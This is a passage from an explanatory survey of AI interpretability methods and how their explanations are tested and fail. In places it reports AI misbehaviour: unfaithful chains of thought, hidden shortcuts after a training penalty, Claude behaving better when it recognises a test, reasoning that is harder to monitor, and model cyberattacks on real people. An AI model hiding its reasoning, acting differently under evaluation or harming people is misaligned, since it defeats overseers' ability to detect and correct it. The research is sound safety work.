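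The method has its own drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders at every layer to limit the number of possible paths between features. As a result, effects through the feed-forward layers are no longer simple sums, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt. The method also doesn't automatically explain why a head ignored the other positions. A team at Fudan University instead replaced the attention layers with readable components as well. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable parts.

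Researchers can also trace an answer without a trained replacement. Arora and colleagues, whose work on verb agreement the previous section described, traced the Dallas question through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude, and steering five of the six changed the model's top answer. Finding the same steps in a different model, by a different method, makes it much less likely that the transcoder created them. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons themselves and acknowledge that the full circuit is too large to read easily.

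Researchers have since tried to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote, and uses language models to describe each group. On the Dallas question, ADAG recovered the two steps without a person interpreting the graph. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

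They then applied the system to a prompt that sometimes makes Llama recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Without any intervention, 28% of the answers were harmful. The researchers generated 50 answers for each change:

| Automatic label of the group | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with its activity doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
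| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |

The result in the first row fits the group's label, although 21% of the answers became incoherent when that group was off. In the last row, switching off the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful answers, when its label suggests they should have become more common. Tracing found groups that affect the answer, but someone who read only the labels would have misunderstood what one of them does.

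*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a simpler system, in which a language model sorts features into groups based on short descriptions of them. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with almost 600 features, compared with one or two hours of a researcher's time. The system found the intermediate state or country for 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing the groups it found made the correct answer less likely.

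Patel and colleagues also compared the system's automatic groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs. A judge model scored about 82% with both kinds when it used a group's description to pick out the passages that activate the group. The automatic groups did better when the judge matched feature descriptions, at 81% against 67%, but that test favours the system, which sorts features by their descriptions.

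When graphs take little effort to read, researchers can also search for mechanisms nobody has thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, had a language model choose ten for review, and judged two of them interesting. In one, the model under study completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork" while features for rivers were active, although the text had not mentioned water. When the researchers let it continue, it wrote about a fork of the Flathead River.

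All these tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and mostly short prompts. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier researchers had found by hand, so the system would be little help in checking an explanation such as Claude's claim that it carried the one.

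## Turning internal activity into words

Even an accurate attribution graph has to be explained in words. The easiest way to get an explanation in ordinary language is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. But Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match its computation, and researchers have since measured how often written reasoning omits something that influenced the answer.

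### What a chain of thought leaves out

To check whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers need to know in advance part of what caused the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. Another presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, in 39%.

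Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission. Further training that rewarded correct answers on hard problems made Claude mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Both models are now old, but training can still make the problem worse. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have overestimated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes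 in its reasoning.

A lender's model could likewise write an acceptable reason for refusing a loan and omit the fact that led to the refusal. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to translate activations directly into words.

### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies the residual stream from a middle layer by the output matrix, which the model itself uses only after the last layer. This produces a ranked list of tokens. The list often makes no sense for earlier layers, because the model represents the same concept differently at different depths.

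The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. For a given layer l, they measured how a small change in each number of the residual stream would change each number in the final residual stream, both at the same position and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged these tables over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

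Jₗ = E[∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₗ(t)]

Here E stands for the average over passages, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t onwards. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average table, apply the model's usual final rescaling, and decode the result with the output matrix W:

lens(hₗ) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗhₗ))

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the output matrix uses the first number as the score for "web" and the second as the score for "spider". The logit lens would read an activation of (3, 1) as "web". But if the rows of Jₗ are (0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1), most of the first number's effect goes to the second. The scores before rescaling are then 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1 for "web" and 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.5 for "spider", so the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first.

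Researchers average the Jacobian over many texts because one from a single prompt would also reflect how the model uses a concept in that text. The average shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Researchers compute the table once for each layer, and each reading then takes very little computation.

For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

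### Five tests of the workspace claim

According to global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in the human brain, many specialised processes work separately, and a person can report and reason with information once it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues claim that the representations found by the lens play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and they note that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that the theory attributes to the brain. Their evidence concerns five properties: report, internal reasoning, deliberate control, flexible reuse and selectivity.

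To test Claude's ability to report its thoughts, researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before Claude gave that answer. When they swapped the lens's vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

Researchers used the same kind of swap to test internal reasoning. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

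These swaps leave open whether other activity representing the same concept would have worked equally well. The researchers therefore built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over suitable prompts. They split it into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 6% to 15% of the variation, yet it had most of the effect:

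| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five answers when Claude named its choice | New answer to a question with an unspoken step |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part that lens vectors can express | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

This is strong evidence that Claude relies on these representations for the two tasks. The evidence that Claude deliberately controls them is weaker. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" topped the lens's list in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by "seven". But just mentioning a topic in the prompt had almost as much effect as telling Claude to concentrate on it, and forbidding Claude to think about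 the topic made little difference. Calling the topic irrelevant made it appear less often than just mentioning it, so Claude has some control over these representations.

Flexible reuse means that different computations can use the same representation. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 such swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength. Swaps of countries worked best and swaps of number words worst. Claude may handle small numbers elsewhere, or represent them in the same place but in a form that the lens doesn't detect.

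The tests of selectivity matter most for explanations because they identify computations that the lens can miss. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal activity. Claude then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

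They found something similar with line breaks, which require Claude to estimate the line's length. No numbers appeared in the lens while Claude was wrapping text, but they did appear when a question required Claude to state the length or use it in another step. A model could therefore routinely use a fact about a loan applicant without that fact ever appearing in the lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues give a similar warning about harmful behaviour that training has made automatic.

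They also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position. When they did this over a wide range of layers, Claude got almost all the questions with an unspoken step wrong, but it classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. On mathematics problems, it lost much less accuracy if it could write out its steps. The written steps probably replaced some of the intermediate results that Claude would otherwise have held internally. So a chain of thought can contribute to the computation and still omit a hint that influenced the answer.

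### Outside checks and a better lens

Anthropic asked an outside researcher who works on auditing Google's Gemini models to assess these findings. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer accepted that models keep intermediate results in a shared internal space and that the lens gives approximate access to it. The reviewer took no strong position on comparing this space to a global workspace and expected the lens to be better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

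The reviewer's team also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The lens found unspoken concepts in multilingual prompts and prompts with typing errors. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is less capable than Claude. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The vectors for "France" and "Paris" may therefore simply be so closely related that changing one acts as a change to the other. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against that explanation and makes the claim about internal reasoning better supported for Claude than for Qwen.

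The Jacobian lens did worse in one test on GPT-2. The logit lens ranked the model's actual next token higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium one (355 million). This comparison is not very informative, because the Jacobian lens is not meant to predict the next token and is worse at it than the logit lens even in Claude. But the Jacobian lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions further ahead, which is closer to its purpose. Neither comparison measured how well the lenses find unspoken intermediate steps, and models this small may take few of them. Still, the results are a reason to test the Jacobian lens on each new model before relying on it.

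In October 2026, Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in an issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The original lens gives every position in the text equal weight, although some contribute mostly noise. The new one groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the groups. In practice, this mostly means discarding groups that give poor readings. It also filters out words that appear for no good reason. In their tests, the new lens was more reliable than the original at finding intermediate steps that the model did not write out.

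Both versions produce a list of single tokens. Claude splits "blackmail" into several tokens, so the word appears only as "black". Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues have experimented with extending them to whole words and phrases, but a list doesn't show how its items are related. If the lens showed "income" and "refuse" while a model assessed an application, a reader could not tell whether the applicant's income was too low, or whether income had affected the refusal at all.

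### Descriptions that a second model can decode

A natural language autoencoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes an activation with a passage of English instead of a list of feature strengths. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented the method.

The method uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The "verbaliser" receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The "reconstructor" sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises the average of

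‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original activation, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The score they report is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions account for, like the R² of a probe.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation from a middle layer as input. To give it a starting point, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and summarise what a language model would need to consider to predict the next words. Training both copies on these summaries gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learned from the same descriptions. A penalty helped keep the text readable. The final scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8.

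This training does not reward descriptions for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their accuracy separately, on five tasks where they knew something the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Training improved results on all five tasks, but sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%, so nearly all of the final accuracy came from the initial training on summaries.

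The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change Claude's behaviour. For the couplet about grabbing a carrot, the description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse and changed related words to match. They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's activity at the line break. About half the time, Claude ended the next line with "mouse" or "house", though some of these lines made little sense. The description therefore captured something about the planned rhyme, even if not every statement in it was right.

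In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. The researchers tested this idea with an attribution graph, which supported it. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while Claude read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did.

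The method takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so anyone studying a long document has to choose which tokens to examine.

### Why a fluent description may be false

Descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more accurate than names or supposed quotations. Statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. But false statements remained common throughout training.

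A false detail can persist because it helps the reconstructor. If the verbaliser always named the same wrong chronicle for texts about Korean history, the reconstructor could learn to associate that title with the right kind of activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues more generally that good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, not that the description is accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true statement harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any particular statement was true.

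Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but not a claim about what the model "believes". To address this, the researchers examined whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises when it is being tested. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any of those tokens mentioned a test. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic test prompts tended to lower the share, and steering Claude towards or away from the idea of a test raised or lowered it as expected.

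These results show that the descriptions respond to some difference between tests and ordinary use, but not that the difference is a belief. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that activity representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes. The same objection would apply to a description stating that a model "was concerned about" an applicant's income.

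Later work has tried to reduce these invented claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) points out that training towards a single reconstruction can fail to reward useful distinctions. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 three-quarters of the time and −2 and 2 one-eighth of the time each. For both descriptions, the best single guess is 0 and the average squared error is 1, so they get the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead model the whole range of activations that fit a description. In Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the gains in useful information while limiting the growth of invented claims.

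In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a hint misled a model, which written reasoning often omits, or that the model silently made something up. Using activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and their changes to the method also reduced false claims. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with long training, so a better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description.

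Example texts would be easier to check than descriptions. If a tool proposed passages that should produce a certain activation, a researcher could run the original model on them and see whether they did. The reconstructor can't provide this check because it is a separate model, trained to interpret the verbaliser's descriptions. Someone would still have to work out what the example passages had in common, though, and researchers who labelled Claude's arithmetic features from examples alone often got this wrong.

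### Asking an activation a question

A verbaliser's description may omit the fact an investigator cares about, but the investigator can ask an activation oracle about that fact directly. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a single model, adapted from the one under study, that answers questions about activations placed in its prompt. Researchers train it on examples where they already know the answer, for instance because an earlier instruction determined what the assistant would talk about.

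Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned verbalisers into oracles in this way. The resulting oracles did better than those with no earlier training on activations. However, a simpler method, first training a model to reproduce the text just before an activation, often worked about as well and used less compute.

Simple rephrasing of a question shifted the oracles' accuracy by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. The oracles also confidently gave made-up answers. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, the researchers asked why the assistant had answered as it did, and one oracle gave an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable.

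Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found an oracle's inventions harder to recognise than a verbaliser's, because the question suggests what a plausible answer would look like. If a lender asked an oracle whether an applicant's age had influenced a refusal, the question would introduce age, so a "yes" would be weaker evidence than a description that mentioned age unprompted. Even an unprompted mention would not show that age had changed the decision.

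## How internal explanations are tested and how they fail

Every method described so far can produce an explanation that sounds right but is false. An explanation is true enough to rely on if it correctly predicts what the model will do in cases that weren't used to find it, and does so better than rival explanations. For a circuit, the main prediction is that its components can do the task without the rest of the model. Researchers can check this directly, so the tests for circuits are stricter than those for labelled features or written descriptions.

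### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The standard tests come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The researchers studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, continues sentences such as "After Ana and Tom left the office, Tom sent a letter to". The model scores "Ana" higher than "Tom", and the researchers attributed this to 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from "Tom", and others copy the remaining name. The researchers measured the behaviour by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's and averaging the result over many sentences.

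A circuit is faithful if it behaves like the whole model when researchers ablate everything else. If the average difference is 4.0 in the whole model and 3.6 when only the circuit works normally, the circuit recovers 90% of the behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit recovered 87%.

The missing 10% may be harmless. The circuit could fall short by 0.4 on every sentence and still score the right name higher each time. But it could instead score 4.0 on 95 sentences out of 100 and −4.0 on the other five, which gives the same average. On those five sentences the circuit picks the wrong name and the model picks the right one, so the model must be using something the circuit leaves out. If the model were choosing between "approve" and "refuse" instead of two names, those five cases might be the applicants with foreign addresses. An average can even hide errors completely, since a circuit that scored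 8.0 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest would appear to recover 100%.

A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task. To test this, researchers remove the same components from the circuit and from the whole model and compare the results:

F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K) for every set K of components in the circuit

Here F is the average score difference, C is the circuit, M is the whole model, and "∖K" means "with K removed". Suppose head A copies the name, and head B takes over only when A is missing. Removing A might lower the circuit's score from 3.6 to 0.6 but the model's score only from 4.0 to 3.2, which would reveal that the circuit lacks B. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in GPT-2. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so researchers test only a small sample.

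The whole model would pass both tests perfectly, but listing every component explains nothing. A circuit must therefore also be minimal, meaning that removing any one component makes a clear difference, at least once certain others are gone. Head B qualifies because it matters once A is removed. Wang and colleagues reported that the three tests supported their circuit but also revealed gaps in it.

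### What a circuit's score depends on

"Removing" a component can mean several things. Suppose a component outside the circuit always favours "Ana" by 2.0, and adds 0.5 when "Ana" is the right answer or subtracts 0.5 when "Tom" is. The whole model scores 4.0 on a sentence where "Ana" is right. The same circuit then gets three different scores on that sentence:

| What replaces the component's output | Contribution that remains | Circuit's score | Share recovered |
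|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Its average over many sentences | 2.0 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Its output on a sentence where "Tom" is right | 1.5 | 3.0 | 75% |

None of these scores is the single correct one. Setting the output to zero also removes the constant preference for "Ana", and it can put the model in a state that no real text produces. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant part, so the test covers only what varies between sentences. Patching in the output from another sentence tests only what differs between the two sentences, so a different second sentence could give a different result. A published faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers state how they removed the other components.

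The result also depends on the direction of patching. If researchers disrupt head A while the model is working normally, head B takes over and A looks unimportant. If they start from a disrupted model and restore only A, the right answer may return, which shows that A is sufficient. If two heads must work together, disrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it.

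A circuit's score can also fall sharply when the wording changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits with 5% of the model's connections and tested each one on several versions of the two-name task. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model perfectly, and 0 means that it recovers none of the behaviour. In one set of results, the circuit found on ordinary two-person sentences scored 0.07 on those sentences, −0.41 on sentences with added filler and −0.62 on sentences with a third person. The circuit found on the sentences with filler scored 0.33 on the ordinary sentences, which is higher than the first circuit's 0.07. Some of this failure may come from the search method or the small size of the circuits, but the task description would have given a user of the method no reason to expect it.

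Testing a circuit on randomly chosen prompts can provide a limited statistical guarantee of how often it agrees with the model. Suppose the two agree on all 100 prompts tested. If they disagreed on 3% of such prompts overall, 100 agreements in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so a researcher can be fairly confident that the true disagreement rate is below 3%. The guarantee applies only to prompts drawn in the same way, and a rate just under 3% would still mean almost 30,000 disagreements in a million loan applications.

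Researchers have also begun to compare methods on shared tests. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes MIB, a 2025 benchmark that tests how well methods find circuits and how well they locate a particular variable inside a model. On the second task, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's own neurons. A benchmark like this shows which method finds better circuits on average, but it can't show that a particular circuit is the right explanation, because another might pass the same tests.

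### Several explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

An even simpler network shows how two explanations can both fit. Let the inputs be a and b, and let the network have four neurons:

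h₁ = ReLU(a − b)  h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)  h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), and anything above 0.25 counts as "true".

| a | b | ½(h₁ + h₂) | ½(h₃ − 2h₄) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Either pair of neurons gives the right answer for every possible input without the other, but the pairs use different methods. Neurons h₁ and h₂ check for "a without b" and "b without a", while h₃ and h₄ check for "at least one, but not both". A researcher who found only one pair would have a perfectly faithful circuit but would miss the other pair's method.

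A completeness test would reveal the problem here, because the network still works after the researcher removes the whole circuit. But Méloux and colleagues found that single circuits could also be ambiguous. Neuron h₃, for example, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A researcher can label it "at least one" by treating any value above 0 as "yes", or "both" by treating only 2 as "yes". Méloux and colleagues accepted a set of labels only if they formed a computation that matched the circuit's activity at every step. Many circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and even under this rule a single circuit could have several valid sets of labels.

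The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tested two different algorithms for "exclusive or". Both made perfect predictions, and each matched more than one group of neurons.

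These networks have only four possible inputs, and a task with more inputs would rule out more explanations. But nobody can list all the candidate circuits in a language model, so finding one good circuit does not show that it is the only one. For a loan refusal, one circuit might use the applicant's income and another the postcode. If both reproduced the decision, the lender could present whichever looked better.

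Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. Researchers can accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the model's behaviour or lets someone control it, or they can set stricter criteria to arrive at a single explanation. Accepting several may be enough for an engineer who wants to fix a fault, but not for an applicant who wants to know whether the postcode counted, because the answer depends on which of the two circuits is chosen.

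### Plausible features in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on AI models has the same problem.

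If a researcher searches a dictionary of a million features for one related to age, and each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking related, about 100 irrelevant features will look related by chance. The researcher can reduce this problem by choosing features using one set of texts and testing them on another.

Interpretability methods also give plausible results for networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples involving input scores, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated system rated the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained models.

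A network with random weights still passes on information about its input, in scrambled form. If a text contains the word "mortgage", some direction in the activations may respond to that word even though the network was never trained. Such a feature reflects the text, so a clear label for it is not evidence that the model learned the concept or uses it.

Findings that rest on interventions in trained models still stand despite this result. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge feature changed what Claude wrote, and an easily labelled feature in a random network could not have done that. But the result does mean that a high interpretability score needs a comparison. Li and colleagues made one in their Othello study by running the same type of probe on an untrained network.

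*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes applying this practice more widely. Researchers would treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. One alternative is that an untrained network would give the same result, but this is often easy to rule out. If the claim is that a lender's model uses income, a harder and more useful test would be whether the model instead uses the applicant's occupation, which is usually correlated with income.

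### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder can also mislead by leaving out information that the model uses. Researchers can measure this loss by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model on it. Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that doing this at one layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through features at several layers would require several replacements and could lose more.

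Published scores made the damage look smaller. Many studies reported the "loss recovered", which compares the reconstruction with deleting the activations altogether. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations set to zero and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is

(12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 97%

But deleting a whole layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. And the remaining 0.3 can be a large loss for a good model, because each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last. Leo Gao, replying to Bushnaq, agreed that this measure gives misleadingly large numbers. Neel Nanda also agreed with the general point, but thought that converting a loss into computing power was hard in practice and that nobody yet knew how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

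An autoencoder's reconstruction errors also change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that reconstructions changed predictions 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activations the same distance in a random direction. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) repeated the test on one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, with a dictionary of 50,000 features. The autoencoder accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the activations, but its errors changed the predictions about three times as much as random errors did. The remaining 13.6% therefore contained a disproportionate share of the information the model uses.

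Claflin thinks the autoencoder misses information about how concepts combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". Claflin therefore trained the autoencoder together with a second component that represents combinations of features. This lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162 and roughly halved the distortion of the model's predictions. But nearly all of this improvement came from the part of the second component that adds features up. The part that captures true interactions reduced the distortion by only 8.6% when used alone. The experiment shows that the errors can shrink substantially, but it gives weaker support for Claflin's explanation of them.

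Replacing the activations may be too strict a test for some purposes. An investigator who wants to find one harmful feature doesn't need the dictionary to reproduce everything else. The features only need to help with that practical task more than simpler methods do.

### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then tested them on detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar requests than an ordinary probe, because the classifier would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples.

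The team reported the opposite in a March 2025 progress update, *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. Linear probes on the model's activations were almost perfect, even on kinds of request absent from their training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The team then made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

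In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported similarly poor results on unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model. They also regretted having measured progress mainly by how well autoencoders reconstructed activations with few features. They could improve this score but could not tell what the improvement meant. Orgad and colleagues mention that on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, prompting or retraining a model often controlled its output better than interpretability methods did.

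These comparisons favour probes because the researchers knew what to look for and had labelled examples of it. OpenAI's sparse autoencoder revealed that a model had acquired a "toxic persona", which a probe for harmful intent wouldn't reveal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that autoencoders are useful for this kind of discovery. A lender that wants to check whether its model represents nationality should probably start with a probe, and use a sparse autoencoder to look for factors that nobody has thought of.

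### Two large teams change direction

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems "far out of reach", though the team did not rule it out or ask others to stop. It recommends giving each project a "proxy task", a measurable test chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress on the larger problem. It also recommends trying the simplest method first.

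The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The usual tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not necessarily the true rate. The researchers had used one steering vector, and no circuit, to find a serious flaw in a safety test. In a talk titled *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda listed this among the cases that had influenced his thinking.

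Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey acknowledges that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

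Investigators depend more on models' internal activity partly because models are writing down less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems, and such investigations often need to establish what influenced a model when it acted.

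The team has had more success in translating internal activity into text. Tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That caution fits the earlier evidence on natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents given these autoencoders did better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents given other tools. A description that contains false statements can evidently still help an investigator find a problem, provided that someone checks it by another method before acting on it.

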